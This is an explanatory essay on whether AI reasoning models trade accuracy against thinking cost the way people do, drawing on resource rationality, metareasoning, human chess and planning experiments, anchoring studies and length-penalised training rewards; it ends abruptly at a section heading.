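# Whether AI Systems Come to Ration Their Thinking as People Do

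## What it means to trade effectiveness against efficiency

An agent trades effectiveness against efficiency when it accepts a somewhat worse choice in order to use less time, memory or attention in making it. A shopper does this by buying the first adequate kettle, and a chess player short of time does it by moving before finishing the analysis. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied this trade-off since the 1950s, and for most of that time the economists and psychologists studied it in people.

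This tradeoff now also arises in language models, some of which write out long stretches of working before they answer. The working uses electricity and takes time, and its length varies a good deal from one problem to the next. These models might ration their thinking as people do, ration it in their own way, or come closer to an agent that simply picks the best option. Distinguishing these possibilities requires fairly exact vocabulary, because two systems can do the same amount of thinking for quite different reasons.

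### The ideal agent and its limited relatives

An ideal agent always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, using no time or computation to work out which one that is. Utility measures how good an outcome is from the agent's point of view. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, write the agent's choice as the action *a* that maximises the sum (strictly, the integral) of u(o) · p(o|a) over all outcomes *o*, where u(o) is the utility of an outcome and p(o|a) is its probability if the agent takes that action.

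This agent is not omniscient. It acts on its own probability estimates, so it can make a good bet and lose. But it never loses because it thought too little or too long, and no physical agent can match that. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* explains that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments because selecting an action requires computation, and computation takes time. Its example is a chess program that searches every line of play to the end. The program will find the right move, but it may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long and lose on time before it finishes.

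Herbert Simon, the American economist and social scientist, started from limits of this kind in the 1950s. He used the term "bounded rationality" for decision-making by agents with limited knowledge, time and computing ability. He thought such agents typically satisfice, which means they search only until an option meets a set standard and then take it. Lieder and Griffiths illustrate this with a person who faces seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. Every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, so the person takes it without looking at the other five. One of those might have paid more, but the person would have had to read them all to find out.

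Satisficing describes a good deal of behaviour, but it leaves open where the standard should sit. Russell and Subramanian grant that researchers have calculated the best standard for certain problems. Their complaint is that Simon's work supplied no general account of how a limited agent ought to be built. They propose bounded optimality: running the program that performs best among all those a given machine can run in a given environment. In symbols, the best program is

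l<sub>opt</sub> = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs *l* in L<sub>M</sub>.

*M* is the machine, L<sub>M</sub> is the set of programs it can run, **E** is the range of environments it may meet, and V is the average utility of what happens when the machine runs a given program in those environments. The standard is attainable because the maximum is taken over programs, not single actions. A personal computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many chess programs. None of them plays perfectly, but at least one has the best expected score under tournament rules, even if nobody knows which.

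Which program is best depends heavily on the kind of time pressure. Russell and Subramanian work through a small case with three procedures. One takes 2 seconds and yields an answer worth 0.2, one takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and one takes 7 seconds for 0.7. If the agent knows it has 7 seconds, it should run the slowest. Now suppose the machine and procedures stay the same, but the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. The slowest procedure then has a 30% chance of finishing in time, for an average value of 0.21. Running the 5-second procedure alone averages 0.25, as does running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one, so either option is better than the slowest procedure.

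Resource rationality, which means making the best use of limited thinking, applies this idea to the mind. Lieder and Griffiths define the resource-rational heuristic for a brain in a given situation as the one, among those the brain can execute, that maximises the expected utility of the result minus the expected cost of getting it. The cost is an opportunity cost, because time and attention used for one decision are not available for the next. In their account, evolution, learning and childhood development have mostly solved this maximisation already, so people can use the solution, often a simple rule of thumb, without working it out in their heads.

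Many behaviours can come out as optimal under the theory if researchers have enough freedom in setting the costs of thinking. They assume a set of mental operations and their costs, derive the best strategy, compare it with behaviour, and revise the assumptions where the two disagree. Calling a behaviour "resource-rational" therefore explains little until someone has fixed the costs independently, or has changed them and observed what happens. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they present the theory as a tool for building models of the mind rather than as a new standard for marking people's judgments right or wrong.

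### When to stop

Metareasoning is deciding what to think about, how, and for how long. Its central quantity is the value of computation, the expected improvement in a decision from one more step of thinking, minus the cost of that step. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the idea its standard treatment in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, writes out a one-step version, under which an agent goes on thinking as long as

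E[V(s<sub>t+1</sub>) − V(s<sub>t</sub>) | s<sub>t</sub>] > κ.

s<sub>t</sub> is the agent's state after *t* units of thinking, meaning what it has worked out so far. V(s<sub>t</sub>) is the utility it can expect from stopping there and giving its best answer, and V(s<sub>t+1</sub>) is the same quantity one unit later. The agent cannot know what the next unit will reveal, so E[ … | s<sub>t</sub>] is the average over the possible results, given its current state. κ (kappa) is the utility the agent gives up by thinking for one more unit. Because the agent makes this judgment before it knows the result, a step can be worth taking and still not improve the answer.

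In a small example of the rule, an agent must choose between two options, one of which is right, and initially has no reason to favour either. It can draw samples, which are like quick, unreliable looks at the problem. Each sample points to the right option 70% of the time, independently of the others, and the agent goes with the majority. With three samples, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. The table continues the calculation for a prize of 1 and three different penalties per sample.

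| Samples | Accuracy | Net value at 0.01 each | Net value at 0.03 each | Net value at 0.05 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.670 | **0.650** |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.754 | **0.694** | 0.634 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.787 | 0.687 | 0.587 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.804 | 0.664 | 0.524 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.811 | 0.631 | 0.451 |
| 11 | 0.922 | **0.812** | 0.592 | 0.372 |
| 13 | 0.938 | 0.808 | 0.548 | 0.288 |

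Accuracy rises with more samples, but by less each time. Going from one sample to three adds 0.084, while going from eleven to thirteen adds only 0.016. With a penalty of 0.01 per sample, the agent does best with 11 samples; at 0.03 it does best with 3, and at 0.05 with 1. An ideal optimal agent, which faces no penalty, would never stop sampling. A satisficer that requires 90% accuracy would take nine samples whatever the penalty. This is close to the best policy at 0.01, but at 0.05 it scores 0.451 after the penalty, compared with 0.650 for a single sample.

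The table goes up in steps of two because adding just one sample to the first doesn't improve accuracy. If the second sample agrees with the first, the choice stands, and if it disagrees, the agent has to break the tie with a coin toss, so accuracy stays at 0.70. An agent that applied the one-step rule literally would therefore stop after one sample whenever sampling carried any penalty, although at a penalty of 0.01 per sample it should take eleven. Russell and Wefald (1989) met the same difficulty in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*. They valued each step of a search as if it were the last, and showed that this assumption is untenable in general. Even so, the Othello program they built on it soundly beat alpha-beta search, then the standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same formula to judge positions.

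The full definition avoids this problem by including the computations that could follow. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement from performing it and then continuing in the best possible way, minus the cost of that whole sequence. Stopping has a value of zero, so the agent stops when no computation has a positive value. In the example, the second sample is worth taking at a cost of 0.01 because it makes a third possible.

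Looking ahead also lets the agent react to what it finds. Suppose it plans three samples and the first two agree. The third has no value because it cannot change the decision, so the agent should skip it and save the money. An even better policy is to keep sampling until one option leads by two. This policy has an accuracy of 0.845 and uses about 3.4 samples on average. At 0.03 per sample, it nets 0.741, against 0.694 for the best number fixed in advance. The number of samples varies between attempts at the same problem, from two when the first votes agree to eight or ten when the votes keep splitting. Lieder and Griffiths describe the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of quick perceptual choices, which works the same way. In that model, evidence for one option minus evidence for the other accumulates until the difference crosses a threshold.

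So two agents can follow the same rule and draw very different numbers of samples. One that pays 0.01 per sample draws eleven times as many as one that pays 0.05, and neither is being careless or obsessive. Raising the prize has the same effect as lowering the cost per sample, because only the ratio of cost to prize matters. If the prize rises from 1 to 5 while samples still cost 0.05, the agent should take 11 samples instead of 1.

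The best number of samples also depends on skill, though less predictably. If the penalty per sample stays at 0.01 but each sample is right 90% of the time, as it might be on an easy problem or for a more capable agent, the best odd number of samples falls from 11 to 3. Three samples already give an accuracy of 0.972, and two more would add slightly less than their combined penalty of 0.02. If the problem is so hard that each sample is right only 55% of the time, the best number is again 3, because each extra pair of samples helps so little. Effort under the rule is highest on problems of middling difficulty, where more thinking makes the most difference. Wang makes the general point that difficulty matters through what it implies about the return on further work, and that the same degree of difficulty can favour going on or giving up.

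An observer who sees an agent take three samples learns very little about it. The agent may have stopped there because each sample uses a lot of resources, because the problem is easy, or because the problem is nearly hopeless. To find out whether the agent follows the rule, the observer has to change the resources each sample uses, the reward for success, or how much each sample helps, and see whether the number of samples changes as the rule requires.

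No agent can apply the full rule exactly in every setting, because deciding how to think is itself work. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves this for several simple cases. In one, an agent must find the best way to divide its time among several problems, using algorithms whose answers improve the longer they run. This task is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every instance in a practical amount of time as the instances grow. Dividing effort among the actions an agent must choose between is at least as hard, even when each action is extremely simple to evaluate. An agent that worked out the ideal amount of thought before every decision could easily spend more effort on that calculation than on the decision. People and machines must therefore use approximations, which may come from a designer, evolution or training.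 An agent follows the rule in this sense if its effort varies roughly as the rule prescribes, even if it never calculates κ or anything like it.

### Reasoning models and the length of their traces

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. To produce an answer, the software runs the network, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next one. A longer output therefore takes more computation.

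A model can do more work on a question, without any change to its network, by producing more text before it answers. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) describes how this practice developed. Researchers first found that models answered better when prompted to write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought. Developers then trained models on worked examples of this kind. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, usually by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. DeepSeek R1, a widely studied reasoning model from China, was rewarded for correct final answers. The intermediate text is called the reasoning trace, and its length in tokens is the usual measure of how much the model has "thought".

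The extra text can make models much more accurate. Hu and colleagues gave models puzzles in which they had to identify which two of up to sixteen variables determined an outcome. As the number of variables grew, ordinary models that had to answer at once failed almost immediately, with accuracy dropping towards chance or zero, while reasoning models stayed close to perfect.

Many reasoning models also have an effort setting, which lets users ask for more or less reasoning without changing the model, often by choosing between levels such as low, medium and high. This complicates any comparison with people, because a person who hurries usually does so to get to something else, while a model on a low setting writes less because somebody has asked it to, and the user or the company that runs it saves the time and money. Training can, however, penalize thinking directly. *Monitor-Generate-Verify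 (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a method by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a model for how much its reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty proportional to the number of tokens. The penalty per token plays the same role as κ.

Psychologists cannot watch a person's thoughts, so they record response time, the interval between question and answer, as a sign of how much processing took place. Trace length is a natural counterpart because it also grows with the amount of work done before the answer, and it is a simple count that researchers can record for every problem. Hu and colleagues found that their models' output grew steadily longer as the number of variables and observations in the puzzle increased, and they suggest that output length might serve as an analogue of human response time.

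Token count is only a rough counterpart to human response time. Seconds and tokens measure different activities, so it makes no sense to ask whether a person who takes forty seconds has thought more than a model that writes two thousand tokens. Wang therefore compares only relative changes, such as whether each system takes proportionally longer on one item than on another. Human response time also mixes several processes, and different models split text into tokens differently. A trace may not faithfully record the computation inside the network, either. Some researchers think much of the text instead helps the model reach an answer, or is a habit that training has rewarded. Trace length alone also can't show whether the extra writing improved the answer, since that requires an experiment that varies the length.

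### Three senses of resembling people

A claim that a model rations its thinking as people do may mean that the longer people take on a problem, the more the model writes. Wang calls the underlying ability "difficulty registration", meaning that a system spends more thinking on harder problems than on easier ones. This kind of resemblance is the easiest to test, since it requires only the average human time and the model's trace length for each problem.

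A stronger claim is that people and models follow the same rule for spending effort. Testing it requires looking at whether a system that has run into difficulty goes on, changes its approach or gives up, and whether it does so for the reasons a person would. Wang calls this deliberation allocation. Two systems may agree closely on which problems are hard, even though one abandons many difficult attempts early and the other writes at length and still gets them wrong. If both spend longer on hard problems overall, a correlation across problems will not reveal this difference.

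The sampling agents show that the inference also fails in the other direction. Suppose one agent has a penalty of 0.01 per sample and another has a penalty of 0.03, and both face an easy problem (each sample is right 90% of the time), a middling one (70%) and a very hard one (55%). The best numbers of samples are 3, 11 and 3 for the first agent, and 3, 3 and 1 for the second. Both follow the same rule exactly, but the first takes by far the most samples on the middling problem, while the second takes no more on it than on the easy one. A researcher who looked only at the ordering would conclude that the agents think quite differently.

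AI systems can also resemble people in their errors. People who save effort with rules of thumb make characteristic mistakes, such as staying too close to a number they have just heard or neglecting how common something is in the population at large. If a model saves effort with the same shortcuts, it should make mistakes in the same places. But shared errors are weaker evidence of shared shortcuts than they seem, because language models learn from text that people wrote and could pick up human mistakes from it without saving any effort. A system might also weigh effort against benefit just as a person does and still go wrong on different problems, because different operations are easy for it. Long multiplication, for example, is slow and error-prone for a person but nearly effortless for a pocket calculator, so the two wouldn't fail on the same sums even if they weighed effort in the same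 way.

Researchers and theorists have drawn three broad expectations from these ideas. One is that AI systems will ration their thinking much as people do, because thinking uses scarce resources for them too. Another is that they will ration it in different ways, because their limits differ so much from those of a human brain. A third is that these limits will matter less as systems grow more capable, so their choices will move towards those of an optimal agent.

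## How people ration their thinking

All three expectations involve a comparison with human thinking, but psychologists disagree about how well people ration it. Some of the strongest evidence that people ration their thinking sensibly comes from chess, where players have limited time and a computer can evaluate every move.

### Chess players and the clock

Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed over 12 million games played on the website Lichess in 2019. Each player starts with a set amount of time, such as 60 or 600 seconds, and loses if it runs out. The researchers asked whether players spent this time on the positions where thinking would help most.

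To measure how much it would help, they used Stockfish, a chess program. A search one move deep gave them the move that a player might choose with almost no thought. A search to a depth of 15, at which Stockfish plays above grandmaster level, gave them a close approximation of the best move. The benefit of computation is the difference between the two:

ΔU = U(m<sub>deep</sub>) − U(m<sub>shallow</sub>).

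U is the player's probability of winning after a move, as estimated from the deep search. In one example, the shallow search picks a queen move that captures a pawn. The deep search shows that this move allows a rook sacrifice and a forced checkmate, and finds another queen move that prevents it, so the benefit of thinking is large. In a second example, both searches pick the same rook capture, so the benefit is zero.

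Players took longer over moves with a higher benefit in all eleven time formats studied. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average time per move rose by about 0.67 seconds in 60-second games and 6.7 seconds in 600-second games, or about 1.1% of the starting clock in both. Thinking time rose fastest at low benefits and then levelled off.

A player cannot know beforehand whether thinking will lead to a better move, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit. They used the five moves that the shallow search ranked highest and a range of possible values for each. The expected benefit is high when several moves could plausibly turn out to be the best. It predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Players thought for longer when the expected benefit was high, even if a deeper search would only have confirmed the first choice. This fits the rule that a step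 of thinking can be worth taking and still change nothing. However, the calculation assumes some knowledge that players lacked, because the researchers used the deep search to set the width of each range.

Stronger players matched their thinking time to its benefit more closely than weaker ones in every format, though the difference was modest. The pattern remained when Russek and colleagues replaced Stockfish's shallow choices with those of a program trained to imitate weaker players. They ran this check because Stockfish's shallow choices might resemble the first instincts of strong players, which would produce the same result.

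### Planning one click at a time

Move times show how long a player thought, but not what about. In experiments published in 2022, psychologists at Princeton University and three other institutions used a computer game to make the separate steps of planning visible. The participant guides a cartoon spider through a web for three moves, collecting points on the way. Each of the 16 places ahead hides a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Clicking on a place reveals its value but brings a three-second wait, and the participant can start moving at any time. Each click represents a step of thinking, and the wait represents the effort that step takes.

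The researchers compared people with a resource-rational model that deducts a fixed penalty from its score for every click. The model follows the clicking policy with the highest expected score after these deductions, taking into account the further clicks that each click makes possible.

The 95 participants in the first experiment came fairly close to this standard. On average they scored 0.92 points less per round than the best policy would have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. They used 81.5% of their clicks to continue a route that was currently the most promising, compared with 51.7% for a random clicker. People also changed the order in which they looked when the largest gains and losses were moved to the beginning or end of the routes. When they could click anywhere and the largest gains and losses were at the end, they were most likely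 to click on a final place first.

People differed from the model in when they stopped searching. The model stops mainly when the best route is far enough ahead of the second best, and the best route's own value matters much less. In a statistical analysis of stopping, the lead had a weight of 1.68 for people and 4.64 for the model, but the best route's own value had almost as much weight for people as for the model (0.82 against 0.99). People were therefore closer to satisficing, since a good route could end their search even when another was close behind.

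They also preferred to plan forwards from the start. When the large values were spread evenly and people could inspect any place, 92.4% of their clicks followed from a place they had already revealed, compared with 75.5% for the model. This habit hurt their performance very little. The researchers suggest that it comes from everyday life, where people often have to work forwards from where they are to discover what they could do later.

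People can plan well without calculating the value of each click. In the first experiment, simple rules that always follow the most promising route best described 41 participants, the full model 45, and other models the remaining 9. The simple rules score almost as well as the full model in that setting. The game also made planning easier than it usually is, because revealed values stayed on the screen and people could practise with immediate feedback.

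### Anchoring as a way to save time

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just considered. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1974 with a wheel of fortune. They spun the wheel and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it landed on. People then estimated the true percentage, and those who had seen a high number gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number, called the anchor, and adjust away from it, but stop too soon.

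*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder et al., 2017) argues that stopping early can be the best use of a person's time. In the paper's model, a person starts with the anchor as the current estimate and considers a small random change to it. If the new value seems more probable than the current one, the person accepts it. If it seems less probable, the chance of accepting it equals its probability divided by that of the current value, so a value half as probable has a 50% chance of acceptance. The person repeats this process, and after enough rounds the anchor no longer affects the estimate.

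Each round takes time, though, so the best number of rounds is the *t* that minimises

E[|x̂<sub>t</sub> − x|] + γt.

Here x is the true value, x̂<sub>t</sub> is the estimate after *t* rounds, and γ (gamma) is the penalty for one round. The average estimate is roughly a · r<sup>t</sup> + x · (1 − r<sup>t</sup>), where *a* is the anchor and each round leaves a share *r* of the remaining distance to x.

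Suppose someone is estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, which is about 70°C, and starts from the familiar 100°C. If each round of adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining distance on average, the first round brings the estimate 6 degrees closer, the fifth about 2.5 degrees and the sixth just under 2. If a round is worth the effort only when it removes at least 2 degrees of error, the person should stop after five rounds, at about 80°C. If half a degree is enough, the person should continue for twelve rounds and stop at about 72°C. These figures ignore the random scatter in individual estimates. Both answers are still too high, but further rounds would reduce the error too little to justify the effort.

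The model predicts that people should stay closer to the anchor when the penalty for taking time is high and move further from it when the penalty for errors is high. Lieder et al. (2018) tested this in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*. They showed people ten earlier departure times and asked them to predict when a commuter would catch a bus. The penalties, set in advance, were 0 or 30 points per second for time and 0 or 10 points per unit for error. In the first experiment, 24 people started from their own anchor, which the researchers inferred from their answers. In the second, 43 people first had to say whether the commuter would leave before or after a given time, which served as the anchor. The table shows how far people moved from the anchor towards the correct answer.

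| Penalty for time | Penalty for error | Adjustment from own anchor | Adjustment from given anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| None | 10 points per unit | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| 30 points per second | None | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| 30 points per second | 10 points per unit | 42.5% | 32.0% |

In both experiments, people adjusted less when time was heavily penalized and more when errors were. The percentages exaggerate the bias because the researchers measured adjustment against the actual departure time, which depended partly on chance. Even an ideal forecaster would underestimate the longest delays and overestimate the shortest. The differences between conditions are better evidence, and so is the effect of the anchor people were given. They predicted an average delay of 12.06 minutes after a high anchor and 10.03 minutes after a low one.

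Evidence from other anchoring tasks is more mixed. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites studies that found no sign of adjustment in the standard version of the task. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* reports that waking people during the night did not strengthen the bias, although grogginess would presumably make each adjustment harder. *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* (Teovanović, 2019) found that susceptibility had little to do with intelligence or with a person's tendency to reflect on a first answer. Among the more reflective participants, however, the more intelligent were clearly less susceptible, which would make sense if ability helps only those who make the effort to adjust. Saving time is probably one of several causes of anchoring.

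### Where people ration badly

People also avoid mental effort when it has no other drawback. In six experiments that Wouter Kool and colleagues published in 2010, participants who were free to choose between two courses of action tended to choose the less mentally demanding one. A wish to avoid mistakes or finish sooner did not fully explain this preference. People seem to treat effort as unpleasant in itself, so they may stop thinking even when they have time to spare and more thought would help.

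People can also work too long. Thomas Nelson and Jacob Leonesio (1988) let people study material for as long as they liked, telling some to aim for accuracy and others for speed. Those aiming for accuracy spent much more time studying but remembered little or no more, which Nelson and Leonesio called the "labor-in-vain" effect. The extra studying was a mistake under any rule that weighs the benefit of more study against the time and effort it takes.

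Nelson and Louis Narens's theory of learning could explain how such a mistake arises. As Oh and Gobet describe it, the theory separates monitoring, in which people judge how their learning is going, from control, in which they decide whether to continue. Learners set a target for how well they want to know the material, and aim higher if they expect to forget some of it. Someone who judges their progress poorly could therefore keep studying long after it had stopped helping, even with a sensible rule for when to stop.

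### Can any behaviour be made to look optimal?

Defenders of resource rationality could explain both findings. Concentration may be unpleasant enough to count as a cost, and people who study too long in a laboratory may have nothing better to do with the time. The main objection to the theory is that researchers can always find such an explanation if they can choose the cost of thinking after seeing the behaviour.

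The planning experiments show how this can happen. The researchers estimated each person's cost per click from the same kind of behaviour the model was meant to explain. Testing the fitted model on held-back rounds guarded against fitting noise, but not against choosing the wrong cost. When people turned out to prefer planning forwards, the researchers added this preference to the model, and its predictions improved considerably. They suggested that planning in any other order takes more mental effort, which may well be true, but they did not measure that effort separately. Such revision is part of the method, but a revised model needs a new test.

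Supporters reply that researchers should measure costs independently or fix them in advance. Russek and colleagues measured the cost of time in chess by counting how often players won from positions of a given strength with a given time left. Because the two players' remaining times often rise and fall together, the researchers isolated the effect of the player's own clock by using only moves where the opponent still had at least 60 seconds (30 in the 60-second games). They calculated the cost of thinking from the fall in the winning rate as a player's time ran down, without reference to how long players had thought. This cost rose more and more steeply as a player used more time, and it depended on how much was left.

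The researchers used these costs to calculate the longest time worth spending at each level of benefit. The calculated times followed the same general pattern as the players' behaviour, levelling off at high benefits and rising in slower formats. The levelling off could also have another explanation, since response times in many tasks rise more slowly as choices get harder, but this explains the differences between formats less easily. The researchers also had to choose a scaling factor to convert the calculated times into average move times, so they tested the shape of the relationship but not the exact amount of thinking.

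The calculation also implied, wrongly, that players would speed up steadily as their clocks ran down. They were slowest in the middle and adjusted less to the time left than they should have. They also kept a different pace in each format, even with the same time left and equally good positions, perhaps because they learn a typical pace for each format and use it as a rule of thumb. These failures are a good sign for the theory because they show that it can be shown to be wrong once somebody has measured what people give up by thinking longer.

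Lieder and colleagues set the point penalties before the anchoring experiments began, and people's adjustments changed in the predicted directions. But they tested only two levels of each penalty. They acknowledge that people might adjust gradually as the penalties change, as the theory says, or might just switch between a fast and a slow way of answering. Participants may also have disliked the effort or wanted to finish early, which the points didn't account for. There is good evidence that people think more when thinking helps more and less when its downsides are greater, but much weaker evidence that they think for the optimal length of time.

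### What a model would have to do

To match this pattern, a language model would have to write its longest reasoning traces where further reasoning was likely to improve its answer, and relatively short ones where a problem was hard but more reasoning would not help. Writing longer traces for harder problems would not be enough. If a developer raised the price of tokens or lowered the reward for a correct answer, the model would have to write less without being told to be brief, and cut the most where extra reasoning was least useful. It would also have to adjust its shortcuts, staying closer to an anchor when tokens were expensive and moving further away when mistakes mattered more.

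A model could do all of this and still be more disciplined than people are. A closer match would include human failings, such as settling for a good option when another is nearly as good, keeping to a habitual pace, avoiding effort that has no other downside, and sometimes working long after the work has stopped helping. Long, useless traces would not be enough to show the last of these. A model might produce them because its training rewarded length, while a person may keep working because they misjudge their progress. Researchers could distinguish these cases by giving the model accurate information about its progress and seeing whether it stops sooner.

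## The view that scarcity makes AI systems economise as people do

Some researchers expect models to ration their thinking much as people do because both are under the same kind of pressure. They argue that computing is scarce for the companies and users who run a model, so training penalises the model for thinking longer. A model trained this way will think most where it helps most, as resource rationality requires. Because models and people work on the same problems, their effort will follow a similar pattern.

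In 2015, Samuel Gershman, Eric Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum named the underlying idea "computational rationality" in the journal *Science* and described artificial intelligence, psychology and neuroscience as converging on it. The idea is close to resource rationality. The claim that machines will come to behave like people is stronger than this claim about research fields, since two engineers can share a theory of rational thinking and still build very different systems.

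The neuroscientists Evelina Fedorenko and Andrea Gregor de Varda, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), come closer to the stronger claim. They found that reasoning models tend to write most on the problems that take people longest. In MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, Fedorenko says that developers "don't care if they do it like humans" and just want correct responses, which makes the convergence "really quite striking". A shared pressure is one natural explanation for the likeness if nobody designed it, but de Varda, in describing the training, mentions only rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones, not any shortage of computing.

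### Who pays for the thinking

Computing is scarce for whoever pays the bill. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* estimates what extra reasoning costs when researchers try to influence a model's choices, for example by presenting one option as the default. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5 used roughly 200 to 500 reasoning tokens per decision step, and a trial took between 1 and 12 steps. With a default option present, low effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort cost over 100 times as much. For an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day, the difference could be hundreds or thousands of dollars a month.

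The model doesn't pay this bill, though, and a rise in electricity prices doesn't change a trained network. Scarcity can affect how much a model writes only if its training included some counterpart to the price, or if somebody tells it to be brief. The argument therefore depends heavily on what happens in training.

### A network that learned when to plan

In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) built a small system in which thinking used up limited time. The system was a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, and it had to navigate a maze of 16 squares. In each 20-second episode, the network first had to find a hidden goal and then return to it from random starting points as many times as it could, earning a reward each time.

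A move took 400 milliseconds of the episode. Instead of moving, the network could do a "rollout", in which it imagined up to eight moves and received the result as a new input. A rollout took 120 milliseconds, or 0.3 times as long as a move, so it was worth doing if it shortened the journey by more than 0.3 moves on average. The researchers trained the network over eight million episodes to collect as much reward as possible, and gave it no instructions about when or how much to plan.

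The trained network used about 30% of its steps for rollouts, and it planned more at the start of a journey and when the goal was far away. It collected fewer rewards when the researchers blocked the rollouts. It also did worse when they kept the number of rollouts the same but shuffled their timing, so it had learned when planning helped as well as roughly how much planning to do.

Jensen and colleagues also gave the task to 94 people, whose bonus depended on how often they reached the goal. Like the network, people thought longer at the start of a journey and far from the goal. To compare individual moves, the researchers ran the network along the routes people had chosen and recorded how likely it was to plan at each point. This probability correlated with people's thinking times at 0.186. Distance to the goal alone correlated more strongly, at 0.272, and controlling for distance reduced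 the network's correlation to 0.070.

A correlation of 0.186 accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in thinking times, and 0.070 for about 0.5%. Both correlations were well above chance, and no model could predict the times perfectly because the time a person takes over one move is noisy. Still, the network resembled people mainly in the broad pattern of planning more for long routes, which need more planning than short ones.

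The experiment is good evidence that a system can learn to think selectively when thinking uses up time, even without being told how. But the 20-second limit built scarcity into the task, and the researchers chose the 120 milliseconds to reflect the speed of mental simulation. Language models often train without comparable constraints.

### Rewarding only correct answers

What a model learns from reinforcement learning depends on how the developer scores its answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, used the simplest score:

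R(q, o) = 1 if *o* contains the correct final answer to *q*, and 0 otherwise.

Here *q* is the question and *o* is everything the model writes in response. The length of *o* doesn't appear in the formula, so a correct answer earns 1 whether it takes 300 tokens or 30,000. In terms of the value of computation, κ is zero. The best policy is to keep writing as long as more writing could make the answer more likely to be right.

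The only limit is a cap that developers set on the number of tokens, and an output that reaches it without an answer receives no reward. The cap works like a deadline, because using more tokens carries no penalty until the output reaches it. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two models whose responses became shorter during training. Early on, some of their outputs were long and repetitive and reached the cap without an answer, so shorter outputs may just have helped them finish. A model can learn to finish before the cap without learning to judge whether each token is worth using.

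By contrast, DeepSeek's R1-Zero gave steadily longer responses as it was trained with reinforcement learning, without first being shown worked examples. DeepSeek attributed the increase solely to "intrinsic adaptation". In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), training for outcomes alone shrank the reasoning to almost nothing, because the model learned to earn the reward with terse answers. Scoring by outcome can therefore lengthen reasoning, shorten it or nearly eliminate it, depending on the task, the starting model and the details of the training method.

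### Putting a price on tokens

A developer can pass the scarcity of computing on to a model directly by subtracting a penalty for length from its reward. In their survey *From Efficiency to Adaptivity*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) write the general aim as performance minus λ times the computation used, averaged over questions. With a penalty of λ = 0.00001 per token, 1,000 extra tokens reduce the reward by 0.01, so they are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point. This is the value-of-computation rule with λ in place of κ.

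Researchers have tried many variations. The table shows simple forms of the main ones, where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *L* is the length in tokens.

| Type of reward | Simple form | Price of 1,000 extra tokens if λ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | c | Nothing, up to the cap |
| Flat price | c − λL | 0.01 |
| Soft budget *B* | c − λ · max(0, L − B) | Nothing below *B*, 0.01 above it |
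| Higher price on easy questions | c − λ<sub>q</sub>L | Depends on the question |
| Target length *T* | c − λ · abs(L − T) | A gain of 0.01 below *T*, a loss of 0.01 above it |
| Price on correct answers only | c · (1 − λL) | 0.01 if the answer is right, nothing if it is wrong |

Only the flat penalty closely matches the theory. A soft budget penalises thinking only beyond a length the developer chooses, and a poor choice can reduce accuracy. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a system for making decisions, a budget of 512 tokens cut reasoning length by about half but lowered accuracy on one test to 52.9%. A target length trains the model to follow a length instruction, and the model can lose reward for finishing early as well as late.

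*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, describes rewards with larger penalties for length on easy prompts and smaller ones on hard prompts. A token uses about the same electricity whatever the question, so the difference in penalties doesn't reflect a difference in electricity use. The developer has decided in advance that hard questions deserve more thought. If the model then writes more on hard questions, it resembles a person because the developer built that pattern into the reward, and scarcity alone may not have produced it.

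Penalising length only in correct answers has a different drawback. Under the simple form in the table, a wrong answer earns zero whether it has 500 tokens or 20,000, so the model never learns that giving up early on a hopeless problem is better than giving up late. Giving up early is one of the main ways a limited agent can save effort. Developers still have a good reason to exempt wrong answers from the penalty, because they don't want to reward them for being short. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) follows a similar principle by giving its length bonus only to shorter responses that are already better than average.

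### Paying for useful thinking

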